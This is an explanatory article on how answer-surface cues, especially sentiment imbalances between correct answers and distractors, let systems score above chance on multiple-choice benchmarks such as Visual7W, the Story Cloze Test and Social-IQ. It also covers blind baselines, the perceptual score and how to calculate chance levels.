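# Answer-option cues in multiple-choice visual benchmarks: sentiment imbalance, language priors and filtering

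## What a multiple-choice visual question is meant to test

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image or a video. Researchers use it to measure how well a system understands a scene, rather than how well it labels single objects. Much of the work uses a multiple-choice form because free-text answers are hard to grade automatically, according to *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017). The system picks one answer from a short list, and a program checks it against the correct answer.

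A benchmark is a fixed collection of such questions on which researchers compare systems. Each item consists of an image or video, a question, the correct option and the wrong options, called distractors. In *Visual7W* (2015), an early benchmark of questions about photographs, each item has four options, and online workers wrote the three distractors without seeing the photograph.

An invented item shows what can go wrong. A twenty-second video shows a man unwrapping a present among friends. His ears go red, he grins, and he looks at the floor. The question is "How does the man feel about the present?", and the options are:

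- (A) He is touched, though a little embarrassed by the attention.
- (B) He is angry.
- (C) He hates it.
- (D) He is bored.

The writer of this item wants the system to find the man, read his face and match what it finds to option A. Basing the answer on what the video shows is called visual grounding. But a system can also reach A without the video, since people are usually pleased with presents. This is a language prior, a guess from text alone that draws on world knowledge or on the usual answers to such questions. A system can even pick A without the video or the question, because A is the longest option, the only positive one and the only one with a qualification, and these features often mark the correct answer in badly written exams. An answer-surface cue is a property of an option's wording that predicts whether the option is correct, without reference to the question or the image.

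All of these routes earn the same point unless the item changes. If the man looks disappointed and the correct answer is B, the system that looks is still right and the two guessers are wrong. If the writer replaces the distractors with options as long and as positive as A ("He is relieved, though he had hoped for something bigger"), the wording no longer helps, and the general truth about presents helps much less. Real items can be similar to this invented one. Social-IQ, a benchmark of videos of social situations, includes the question "How does the boy feel?", with the correct answer "The boy feels excited." Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, traced much of the success on that benchmark to the tone of the answers.

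### Chance level

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. When one option is correct, random guessing is right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. If the labels are uneven, a system with no skill does best by always giving the most common label, so the accuracy of that strategy is the chance level.

Social-IQ illustrates all of these cases because researchers have used it in three formats. Each of its questions has four correct and three incorrect answers (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2023, *DeSIQ*). Chance is 50% when one correct answer appears with one incorrect answer, and 25% when it appears with three. Gat and colleagues instead gave the model a single answer to judge true or false. Four in seven answers are true, so a model that always replies "true" scores 57.1%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore ten points above chance in the first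 format, 35 points above chance in the second, and less than three points above the always-"true" score in the third.

To compare results across formats, one can measure how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score a model has covered. In the run by Gat and colleagues, the original Social-IQ baseline, which used the video, scored 64.84% on the true/false version. That score is 7.7 points above chance, or about 18% of the 42.9 points between chance and a perfect score. The same progress on four-option items would be an accuracy of 38.5%.

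If a benchmark mixes items with different numbers of options, its chance accuracy is the average over items of one divided by the number of options. If the correct answer is in position B more often than elsewhere, always choosing B scores above chance, so *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that always picks the most frequent position. The paper also gives a sampling margin of about five percentage points for accuracy measured on 300 items, so a score of 28% on 300 four-option items can't be distinguished from the 25% expected by chance.

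### Four ways to present an item

Researchers separate these routes to an answer by withholding parts of the item. An options-only test gives the model only the answer options. A blind test adds the question but no image or video. A third condition gives the image and options without the question, and the fourth is the ordinary test with everything present. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all four on six medical benchmarks with 13 configurations of open models. Chao and colleagues had earlier run the same four on Visual7W with a small neural network, and had also tested people under three of them on a subset of 1,000 items.

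| What the test-taker receives | Visual7W, trained network | Visual7W, people | Six medical benchmarks, 13 model configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | – | 29.71% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% | 43.84% |
| Everything | 65.7% | 88.4% | 62.63% |

Chance accuracy is 25% on Visual7W and ranges from 17.24% to 24.95% on the medical benchmarks, depending on the number of options. The columns are not strictly comparable because Chao and colleagues trained their network separately for each condition, which let it learn patterns in the benchmark, while Wang and colleagues prompted existing models.

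On Visual7W, people who had the question and the options gained 52 points when they could also see the photograph, while the network gained 7.5. The photographs evidently help in answering these questions, yet a system could come within a few points of its best score without them.

A model can get a good score on multiple-choice visual questions by reasoning about the image, by using shortcuts, or by a mix of both. Wang and colleagues call it "reasoning inflation" to treat such a score as direct evidence of reasoning about the image when shortcuts could have produced some of the correct answers.

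**Question and options.** The most common check is the blind test, which gives a model the question and options without the image or video. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of awareness of one's surroundings, uses it to estimate what language alone contributes. Accuracy above chance shows that some items can be solved without sight, but not why. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found accuracy well above chance without video on all six video benchmarks they tested, but declined to name a cause from that result alone. The cause could be language priors, flaws in the items, or a model's exposure to the test questions during training. In the invented item, a blind model could use either the general truth about presents or the conspicuous option A, and a correct answer would not show which it used.

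The **image and options** condition, which leaves out the question, reveals a different weakness. A model can do well by using the picture without understanding the question. This happens in Visual7W because workers wrote the distractors without seeing the photographs. For "What animal is running?", a worker will offer a tiger, a lion and a cat beside the correct answer, a dog, so anyone who can spot a dog in the photograph can answer correctly. People scored 75.3% with only the images and options. This check is still used, for example in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark.

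Showing a model only the options is the one condition that isolates them, so success here is the closest to direct evidence of an answer-surface cue. It is not proof, because options carry facts as well as style. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) discuss a text item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model without the question may choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is an odd-one-out shortcut. It may also notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and answer that. To separate the two, they have models guess the missing question as well as the answer, and count a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guessed question does not match the real one.

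The second kind of success is common. Large language models beat the majority baseline from the options alone in 11 of 12 pairings of model and benchmark tested by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*. Later models that reason in writing before they answer do it quite well. Without seeing any questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7% of items from ARC, a grade-school science test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read samples of such reasoning. When a model tried to guess the missing ARC question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. They treat written reasoning as soft evidence, since it need not report how a model arrived at its choice, but the gap is hard to explain if the guessed questions had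 no effect on the answers.

In a text benchmark, a model that reconstructs a science question from its answer options and then answers it has still used the knowledge that a science test is meant to measure. This excuse does not carry over to visual benchmarks, because a model can reconstruct "How does the man feel about the present?" from a list of four feelings without seeing the man.

A low score on a test that hides part of the input does not rule out shortcuts, either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with a text task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They planted a code word in each sentence so that only the pair of words revealed the label. A model given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score perfectly without understanding either. Similar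 shortcuts occur naturally in visual benchmarks. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched a large set of questions about photographs for simple rules that predict the answer. One rule was that if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis". It held for 98% of the 667 training examples it covered, but it fails on a question about the sports field in the background, where the answer is soccer. About 90% of the rules they found combined words with objects, so a test that removes the image or the question would miss them.

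### Knowledge and the habits of a benchmark

A model can answer a visual question correctly without seeing the image for two kinds of reasons, which call for different remedies. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate knowledge-based shortcuts, which come from a language model's general training, from statistical shortcuts, which come from regularities in one benchmark's questions and answers. A model can use a knowledge-based shortcut to answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" because refrigerators are all about the same height. Statistical shortcuts require no knowledge of the world. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, is "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, the answer is books in 60 of the 64 questions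 where they are an option, and a bookcase in none of 42.

Answer-surface cues belong with the statistical kind, because differences in length or sentiment between correct and wrong answers come from how people or programs wrote the options, not from facts about the world. General knowledge and statistical cues are sometimes hard to tell apart. A model that answers "blue" when asked the color of the sky may be drawing on general knowledge or on the frequency of "blue" in its training questions, and the output is the same.

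Training can help to distinguish knowledge of the subject from reliance on a benchmark's patterns, because a model has to learn those patterns from the benchmark's own items. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, its score without visual input rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions that demand a lot of knowledge, the same training added almost nothing by their main measure and 5.4 points by another. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, most likely because it knew the material.

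An older result supports this. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a model on images and options from Visual7W, and it scored 63.8%. When they trained it on a different benchmark and tested it on Visual7W, it scored 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of what it had learned evidently applied only to the benchmark it was trained on.

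A designer can even out the counts or rewrite the distractors, but knowledge is harder to design around. The designer can drop questions about objects that barely vary in size, find unusual examples of them, or accept that the benchmark measures knowledge and say so.

### How an inflated score misleads

The concern that models can answer visual questions without using the image is nearly as old as the task. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, in the leading dataset of the time, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. When they paired each question with two similar photographs that had different answers, the accuracy of a language-only model trained on the old data fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and the accuracy of models that used images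 fell by a similar amount.

Shortcuts weaken the inference from a model's score to the ability being tested. In Song and colleagues' formula, the part of the score that can count as evidence of that ability is *s* − *c* − *ε*, where *s* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the chance level and *ε* is the largest margin over chance that any shortcut reaches. For the medical benchmark averages above, taking the blind score as the shortcut leaves 62.63 − 53.96 = 8.67 points. Even a positive remainder shows only that the shortcuts tried so far don't fully explain the score.

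The remainder also doesn't measure how often a model uses the image, because a model may use the image on an item that it could have guessed without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that text models trained on data full of shortcuts still changed their answers when the rest of the input changed. A high blind score means that the benchmark score doesn't prove a model can see, but it doesn't show how well the model sees.

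When questions can be answered without the visual input, a higher benchmark score can be mistaken for progress in visual understanding. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from the same templates as VSI-Bench, and its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points. The same training raised the score by 18.8 points with the video switched off, so most of the gain probably did not come from better spatial understanding.

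## How people who write wrong answers make them recognisable

The writer of a multiple-choice item can write the correct answer by describing what she sees in the scene, such as who is present, what they are doing and perhaps a detail that complicates it. For a distractor, she needs a sentence that is false but plausible. The scene is little help with that, and the nearest source of material is the correct answer she has just written.

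Suppose the correct answer is "She is proud of the cake, though she worries that it is too sweet." The writer can negate it ("She is not proud of the cake"), reverse its mood ("She is ashamed of the cake") or exaggerate ("She thinks it is the worst cake ever baked"). A tired writer may just put "She is hungry". These distractors are usable and take seconds to write, but they have recognisable wording, such as a "not", a gloomy adjective, a superlative or a conspicuously short sentence. This wording doesn't prove that an option in a single item is wrong, because many correct answers also contain "not" or a gloomy adjective. It becomes a cue when it appears more often in distractors than in correct answers over hundreds of items.

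### How fair items add up to an unfair set

Writing a wrong answer by reversing the mood of the correct one creates a sentiment imbalance only if the correct answers already lean one way. For example, a benchmark might have ten short videos from a birthday party, each with one two-option question. In eight of the videos the person asked about is enjoying the party, and in the other two they are not. One item asks how the grandmother feels about the song, and the options are "She is delighted by it" (correct) and "She is irritated by it". Another asks how the boy feels about losing a game, and the options are "He is upset" (correct) and "He is pleased".

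A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either item alone. The options are about equally long, both concern the question, and grandmothers sometimes find songs irritating. But across the set, eight of the ten correct answers are positive and eight of the ten distractors are negative. If a positive option counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, the correct answers average +0.6 and the distractors −0.6. A system that always chooses the more positive option scores 80% without the video or the question, against 50% for guessing. In general, if a share *p* of the correct answers is positive and every distractor reverses the mood, this rule scores *p*. The gap between the two averages is 4*p* − 2, which is zero only when half of the correct answers are negative.

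If each item has three distractors, all with the opposite mood to the correct answer, the same rule still scores 80%, while chance falls to 25%. The correct answer is also the only option with its mood, so choosing the odd one out scores 100%, even if the correct answers are evenly split between happy and unhappy.

### The Story Cloze Test

The best-documented case is a text-only benchmark, the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads the first four sentences of an everyday story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues built it by showing online workers the openings of 13,500 stories and asking for a right and a wrong ending to each (*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, 2016). Both endings had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. In one item, Karen goes to a concert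 with her new college roommate and has a wonderful time. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate", and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate."

The same worker wrote both endings of a pair, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Three other workers then rated how much sense each story made with each ending. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only the 3,742 cases in which all three gave the top rating to the story with the right ending and the middle rating to the story with the wrong one. People scored 100% on these cases, while the best automatic system the researchers tried scored 58.5%, about seven points better than always choosing the first ending.

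A year later, a very simple classifier did much better without the story. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a text, to estimate whether an ending was right or wrong. The features were the ending's length, short sequences of words (with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their grammatical category) and sequences of four characters. They trained the classifier on one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other. When it judged endings one at a time, it labelled 64.5% correctly, against 50% by chance. In the real task, exactly one of two endings is right, so when the classifier gave both the same label, they reversed the less confident one. Accuracy rose to 72.4%, within 2.3 points of the best published system. A language model that they trained on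 the story corpus, and that also used the story's four sentences, reached 67.7%.

The traces are mostly small things:

| Feature | Right endings | Wrong endings |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 8.75 words | 8.47 words |
| Tone | more enthusiasm, such as "!" | more negative words, such as "hates" |
| Reference to people | more pronouns | more often start with a proper name |
| Grammar | more adjectives, more use of "and", past-tense verbs at the end | more "-ing" verbs, nouns at the end |

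A length difference of a quarter of a word is too small to identify the right ending on its own. The classifier works because it combines many such differences, only some of which involve sentiment.

Schwartz and colleagues attribute the differences to the writing task, and the stories' original endings support this. The person who wrote the first four sentences of each story also wrote a fifth. These original endings are as correct as the right endings that workers added later, yet the classifier told the two groups apart 68.5% of the time. The originals were longer, at 11 words on average, and had more exclamation marks. Some of that could be because different people wrote them, but that can't explain the differences between right and wrong endings, because the same worker wrote both endings in each pair. People seem to write differently when they finish their own story, finish somebody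 else's, or write a wrong ending. Schwartz and colleagues note a resemblance to findings from research on lying, where deceptive text had fewer pronouns and more negative words. They suggest that the task changes the writer's state of mind, but call for further work to confirm it.

In *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, Mihaylov and Frank (2017) reached almost the same result by a different method, representing sentences as averages of vectors that encode word meanings. Their best classifier scored 72.4% with the story and endings and 70.7% with the endings alone. They suspected the cause was the workers' reporting bias, meaning that what people choose to mention differs from what is typical.

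### How much of the difference is sentiment

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, measured the tone of right and wrong story endings with two automatic tools. VADER, which uses a dictionary of words rated as positive or negative, gave the right endings a mean of 0.146 and the wrong ones 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1, a gap that would almost never arise by chance in a sample this large. A Stanford tool gave 2.04 and 2.02, which are not significantly different. A benchmark's makers could therefore find a clear sentiment imbalance or none, depending on the tool they use.

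The practical value of the gap is also uncertain. A classifier that used only VADER's score, length and a measure of grammatical complexity was right 50.3% of the time, about chance. This is surprising, because the difference in means should make guessing the more positive ending at least modestly more accurate than that. A classifier that used only sequences of words and grammatical categories reached 69.7%, and one that used all the features reached 71.5%. In this benchmark, then, the particular words and constructions in an ending predict whether it is wrong better than its overall tone does. The character sequences "not" and "sn't" were more common in wrong endings. So was "pizza", perhaps because workers who needed a wrong object quickly thought of a common one.

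Other researchers used sentiment differently, by comparing the tone of each ending with the tone of the story:

| System | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostafazadeh and colleagues | Ending closest in tone to the whole story (Stanford tool) | 49.2% |
| Mostafazadeh and colleagues | Ending closest in tone to the story's last sentence (Stanford tool) | 52.2% |
| Flor and Somasundaran (2017), in *Sentiment Analysis and Lexical Cohesion for the Story Cloze Task* | Ending with the same polarity as the story (expanded VADER dictionary) | 60.7% |
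| Chen, Chen and Yu (2018), in *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion* | Ending closest to the tone that a small neural network predicts | 58.7% |

The 60.7% covers the 86% of test stories in which the dictionary found any sentiment to compare. For the rest, Flor and Somasundaran chose the ending whose words were more closely associated with the story's last sentence, and the combined system scored 62.0%.

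Flor and Somasundaran argue that tone is a legitimate part of understanding a story, since a run of happy events makes a sudden miserable ending incoherent unless a word like "unfortunately" prepares the reader. This is reasonable, and a system that matches the ending to the story isn't relying on a cue in the answers alone. But when a story is positive, their rule of choosing the ending that matches it selects the same sentence as a simpler rule of choosing the positive ending. They don't report a score for the simpler rule, so some of their ten points above chance may come from favouring positive endings. In the mood-reversed examples printed in these papers, the right ending is often the cheerful one. Karen makes a friend, a landscaper's boss praises him (the wrong ending has him fired), and Jackson is glad that he grew a beard.

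Chen and colleagues removed the sentiment component from a model that also used a large pre-trained language model and a database of common knowledge, and accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.2%. They suspect that the language model had already picked up the tone of the text. A strong model can use the tone of the options without a dedicated component, so a benchmark's makers can't rule out a sentiment shortcut just because a system does no explicit sentiment analysis.

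### Asking the writers for better distractors

If the writing task creates the cues, better instructions might prevent them. Some evidence comes from COPA, an older text benchmark that asks which of two sentences goes with a premise. For "I put my plate in the sink", the alternatives are "I finished eating" and "I skipped dinner". Its writers were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. The classifier from Schwartz and colleagues scored only 53.2% on it. This result is encouraging, but COPA has 1,000 examples, about a quarter as many as the Story Cloze Test, and a classifier is less likely to find a pattern with less data.

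Sharma and colleagues tried new instructions for writing the Story Cloze Test, using 5,000 new stories. In one version, workers again wrote a right and a wrong ending, but both had to stay on the story's subject, differ by no more than two words in length and, where possible, have a similar tone. In the other version, workers received a complete story and changed its last sentence until the story no longer made sense. They could not change the length by more than three words or simply insert "not". A classifier that saw only the endings scored 70.9% on the first version and 69.5% on the second, only slightly below its 71.5% on the old benchmark.

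Three workers then checked each new story, and only stories on which all three agreed were kept. On the resulting benchmark, version 1.5, the endings-only classifier still scored 64.4%, which is 14 points above chance, by using residual cues, the answer-surface cues that remain after such efforts. The leading system, which used the events and tone of the story, fell from 77.6% on the original test to 60.8% on the new one, so its original score was inflated.

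### Handwritten and question-switched answers in SocialIQA

Another remedy is to obtain wrong answers without asking anyone to write them. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) did this for about half of the wrong answers in *SOCIAL IQA*, so the two kinds could be compared directly. SocialIQA is a text benchmark of about 38,000 three-option questions on everyday situations, and is unrelated to the video benchmark Social-IQ.

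For each situation, workers wrote a question, two correct answers and two wrong answers. The wrong answers were meant to resemble the correct ones in topic, length and style but be subtly incorrect. In a separate task, workers were given a different question about the same situation and wrote two correct answers to it. In one situation, Alex spilled food all over the floor. The benchmark's question is what Alex will want to do next, and the answer is to mop up. The other question is what Alex needed to do before this, and workers answered "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat", which are sensible answers to that question but wrong for the benchmark's. Sap and colleagues call these question-switching answers.

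To compare the tone of the three groups, they used a dictionary that rates 20,000 English words on valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). They expressed each difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, values below 0.2 are small. Question-switching answers differed from correct answers by at most 0.1. Handwritten wrong answers differed from them considerably more in valence and dominance, but arousal was similar across all three groups.

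The situation and the pool of workers were the same, so the difference most likely comes from asking for a wrong answer. A worker who answers a different question is still describing something, and the answer reads that way. However, the comparison gives the size of the differences but not their direction, so it doesn't show that the handwritten wrong answers were more negative. The alternative questions may also have contributed a little, because people use different words for reasons and feelings.

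The options still contained cues to the right answer, even though their average tone matched on three scales. Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, a language model of the time, on the finished benchmark's answers alone, and it chose correctly 45.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They had already used a classifier of writing style to remove the easier test items. The final options mix handwritten and question-switching answers, so the result can't be attributed to either kind.

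### When the imbalance is true of the world

Some of the imbalance may reflect real life. People in ordinary videos are probably content more often than not, so a representative sample of scenes will have mostly positive correct answers. A system that expects people to enjoy birthday parties is usually right, and a designer who forces half of the answers to be negative would be testing it on less typical situations than it will encounter in use.

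But the events in the videos determine only the tone of the correct answers. The writer chooses the tone of the distractors, and the cue is the difference between the two. In the birthday example, suppose that eight in ten distractors are also positive, whatever the mood of the correct answer. An item might now ask whether the grandmother is delighted by the song or amused by the singer's mistakes. The correct option is the only positive one in 16% of items, and the distractor is the only positive one in another 16%. In the remaining 68%, both have the same mood. Choosing the positive option, and guessing when the options have the same mood, then scores 50% on average, although the people in the videos are as happy as before.

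Mostafazadeh and colleagues held that an item in the Story Cloze Test should ideally not be answerable without its story. For example, "He was mad after he won" is less likely in real life than "He was cheerful after he won", whatever the story. They required wrong endings to make sense on their own, partly to keep such pairs rare.

The case for control is stronger when the benchmark is meant to test vision. In the original birthday set, a system that always chooses the happy option gets the eight contented people right and the two unhappy ones wrong. Only items where the usual guess is wrong can test whether the system can read a face, and a realistic sample has few of them. Designers who want to keep the natural proportions can at least report accuracy separately for items with positive and negative correct answers, which here would be 100% and 0%.

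A distractor that matches the correct answer's tone is harder to write, though, and more likely to be arguably true. The grandmother may well be both delighted by the song and amused by the mistakes, but she is unlikely to be delighted and irritated at once. Writers reverse the mood partly because it guarantees that the distractor is wrong. People answered 84% to 87% of a sample of SocialIQA questions correctly, compared with 100% on the Story Cloze Test. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but answers that truthfully describe the same situation are probably harder for people to reject, too.

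## Sentiment as a guide to the right answer in Social-IQ

The videos in Social-IQ show people talking, arguing, joking or celebrating, and the questions are about what they feel, what they want and why they behave as they do. In *Social-IQ*, Zadeh, Chan and colleagues (2019) aimed to build a test that a system could pass only by following the words, voices and faces in a scene. They used trained writers and several rounds of checking, but the answers still have a sentiment imbalance that a very simple program can use.

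### How Zadeh and colleagues built the benchmark

Zadeh and colleagues started with 2,000 YouTube videos in which a face was visible in at least 80% of the frames. Two trained annotators watched each one to check that it showed a social situation, and 1,250 passed. The parts the questions cover add up to 1,239 minutes, about one minute per video. Each video has six questions, 7,500 in total, and each question has four correct and three incorrect answers. The questions must concern people. They rejected "What is the man picking up?" but accepted "Is the man lifting the box under pressure?", because its answer depends on how the man is coping. A third of the questions begin with "why" and about a quarter with "how".

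Fifty undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University wrote and checked the items over 14 months. For each video, two of them wrote three questions each, with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Another pair checked this work and sent back any question they disputed. Two more students then took three of the six questions each and, without seeing the existing answers, added three correct and two incorrect answers per question. A final pair checked that the answers were varied and correctly labeled.

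This checking is the only filtering that Zadeh and colleagues describe. People judged whether an answer was true of the video, without using a model to find answers that were easy to guess. For the invented question about the man and his present, "He is touched" and "He is angry" would both pass, because the first is true, the second is false, and the two are varied. The students also had to invent every incorrect answer, a task that seems to lead writers to use negative wording.

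Zadeh and colleagues checked Social-IQ for cues. They compared the lengths of correct and incorrect answers, which average 10.46 words, and found similar distributions. They also trained a small neural network on the questions and answers without the videos. It scored 57.02% in the binary form of the test, where they put chance at 50%, and 28.61% with four options. They concluded that the benchmark had minimal bias, but they did not test the answers alone or their tone.

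The binary figure is also hard to interpret. Zadeh and colleagues describe the binary test as judging whether a single answer is correct. If the blind network judged all seven answers to each question, chance would be 57.14%, and the network would have learned nothing useful. The best system in the paper, which scored 64.82% with video, sound and transcript, would be less than eight points above guessing, while people scored 95.08%. Guo and colleagues instead describe the binary form as one correct answer against one incorrect answer, which does fit a chance level of 50%.

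### The perceptual score

Gat and colleagues swapped an input for the same kind of input from another test item, rather than withholding it as a blind test does. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the perceptual score and use it to estimate how much a trained model relies on each input.

In their true/false format, an item could combine the video of the man with the present, the question about his feelings and the answer "He is touched, though a little embarrassed by the attention." If the model correctly outputs "true", its accuracy on this item is 1. The procedure then replaces the video five times, each time with one from a randomly drawn test item, perhaps two people quarrelling in a car park, and keeps the question, answer and label. If the model still outputs "true" four times out of five, its accuracy falls to 0.8, and the item's score for the video is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The score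 is negative when the model does better with the wrong video than with the right one.

Averaging over all test items gives the score for an input *M*:

*P*(*M*) = (*A* − *A′*) / *Z*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy with everything in place, *A′* is its average accuracy when *M* comes from a random test item, and *Z* is a normalising factor. Gat and colleagues use two versions of *Z*:

- **Task normalisation** sets *Z* = 1 − *c*, where *c* is the chance level. It expresses the loss as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score.
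- **Model normalisation** sets *Z* = *A*. It expresses the loss as a share of the model's own accuracy.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 64% when each video is replaced with one from another item, and chance is 60%. The raw loss is 6 points. Task normalisation divides this by the 40 points between chance and a perfect score, giving 15%, while model normalisation divides it by the model's original 70% accuracy, giving 8.6%. Task normalisation is for comparing different benchmarks, and model normalisation is for comparing models on one benchmark. If swapping the videos lowers two models to 50%, one from 70% and the other from 90%, the raw losses are 20 and 40 points, although both models have lost all their accuracy above 50%. Model normalisation gives 29% and 44%, which is a smaller gap.

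The method needs no retraining and can be applied directly to the model whose accuracy is being interpreted. However, its results are specific to that model. Gat and colleagues generated artificial data in which the label depended on the product of two inputs and, to a varying degree, on a third. Swapping either of the first two inputs lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, which can't represent a product, by less than one point on average. The same swaps lowered a small neural network's accuracy by about 36 points, although the inputs carried the same information in both cases. A low score for video on Social-IQ therefore means that a particular model made little use of the videos, and a better model might make more.

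### What swapping the inputs did to models of Social-IQ

Gat and colleagues tested a reproduction of the original Social-IQ baseline and a stronger model using factor graph attention, a method for determining which parts of each input matter given the others. With all its inputs intact, the stronger model scored 67.38%, against a chance level of 57.14%.

| Input from another item | Accuracy of the stronger model | Loss in points | Task-normalised | Model-normalised |
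|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 57.11% | 10.27 | 23.96% | 15.24% |
| Video | 64.42% | 2.96 | 6.91% | 4.39% |
| Question | 65.19% | 2.19 | 5.11% | 3.25% |

The baseline lost 8.11 points for the answer, 1.05 for the video and 0.52 for the question. (In their discussion, Gat and colleagues give the stronger model's scores for answer and video as 15.24 and 3.25, but 3.25 is the figure for the question. The comparison comes out much the same.)

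The large loss for the answer is expected, because the label marks whether the original answer was true. No model can do well without that answer, and a perfect model would lose even more. The small losses for the video and question are odd, because a system that understood the scenes should do badly when given the wrong scene or question. These models judged "The boy feels excited" almost equally well whatever the question was and whoever appeared in the video.

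Gat and colleagues confirmed this by training a classifier on the answers alone. It scored 68.65%, nearly four points above the baseline that used every input and slightly above the stronger model. The stronger model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it learned anything extra from the questions and videos.

The accuracies after swapping answers need some caution. The swap makes the predictions of a classifier that sees only the answer random with respect to the labels, so its expected accuracy is (3 + *q*)/7, where *q* is the share of answers it calls true. Gat and colleagues report 57.29% for this classifier. To reach that figure, it would have to call practically every answer true, but then it could not have scored 68.65% before the swap. Some detail of the procedure must differ from the description. A classifier that called four in seven answers true would drop to about 51%, so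 the reported drops in accuracy from swapping answers are probably too small. Larger drops would strengthen the finding that the models rely on the answer.

### A sentiment classifier with no training

To find out what the models were using, Gat and colleagues read items on which the video made little difference. The true answers tended to sound positive, and the false ones contained negative-sounding words. For a question about how a man and a woman feel about each other, the false answer is "They feel uncomfortable around each other." In an item where the video did matter, the true answer is "She wants to remain strong", which has no obvious tone.

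They then applied a ready-made sentiment classifier from NLTK, a widely used language-processing toolkit, to the answers. The classifier had not been trained on Social-IQ, so it could not have learned the benchmark's patterns. It could only classify sentences as positive, negative or neutral.

| System | Inputs | Trained on Social-IQ | Accuracy | Points above always replying "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
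| Always "true" | None | No | 57.14% | 0 |
| Original baseline | All | Yes | 64.84% | 7.70 |
| Sentiment classifier | Answer | No | 66.70% | 9.56 |
| Stronger model | All | Yes | 67.38% | 10.24 |
| Answer-only classifier | Answer | Yes | 68.65% | 11.51 |

Reaching 66.7% in this format takes a large sentiment imbalance. Suppose the rule is to reply "false" when an answer sounds negative and "true" otherwise. If a share *n* of the correct answers and a share *m* of the distractors are negative, the rule scores (4(1 − *n*) + 3*m*)/7. This beats always replying "true" only if *m* is more than a third larger than *n*, so the rule would not reveal a milder imbalance. With 20% of correct answers negative, the rule gains nothing until more than 27% of the distractors are negative, and it reaches 66.7% when 49% are.

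### From a difference in tone to a score

Most benchmarks show the options together, so a system can compare them, and even a small difference in sentiment between correct options and distractors helps it choose. Suppose that in a hypothetical benchmark, 50% of correct options are positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative, while 25% of distractors are positive, 30% neutral and 45% negative. Each option's sentiment is independent of the others in the same item. The system picks the most positive option and guesses among ties.

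With one correct option and one distractor, there are nine combinations:

| | Distractor positive (25%) | Distractor neutral (30%) | Distractor negative (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct option positive (50%)** | 12.5%, tie | 15%, right | 22.5%, right |
| **Correct option neutral (30%)** | 7.5%, wrong | 9%, tie | 13.5%, right |
| **Correct option negative (20%)** | 5%, wrong | 6%, wrong | 9%, tie |

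The rule picks the right answer in 51% of items and the wrong one in 18.5%. The remaining 30.5% are ties, and it gets half of those right. Its accuracy is 51 + 15.25, or about 66%, without using the question or the video.

With three distractors, the rule's accuracy depends heavily on the tone of the correct option. If that option is positive, the rule picks it 68.4% of the time, counting its share of ties. If it is neutral, the rule can succeed only when no distractor is positive, and accuracy falls to 23.0%. If it is negative, all three distractors must also be negative and the rule must then guess correctly among four tied options, so accuracy is only 2.3%. Weighted by 50%, 30% and 20%, these rates average 41.5%, against 25% for guessing. The rule's gain over chance is about 16 points in both formats.

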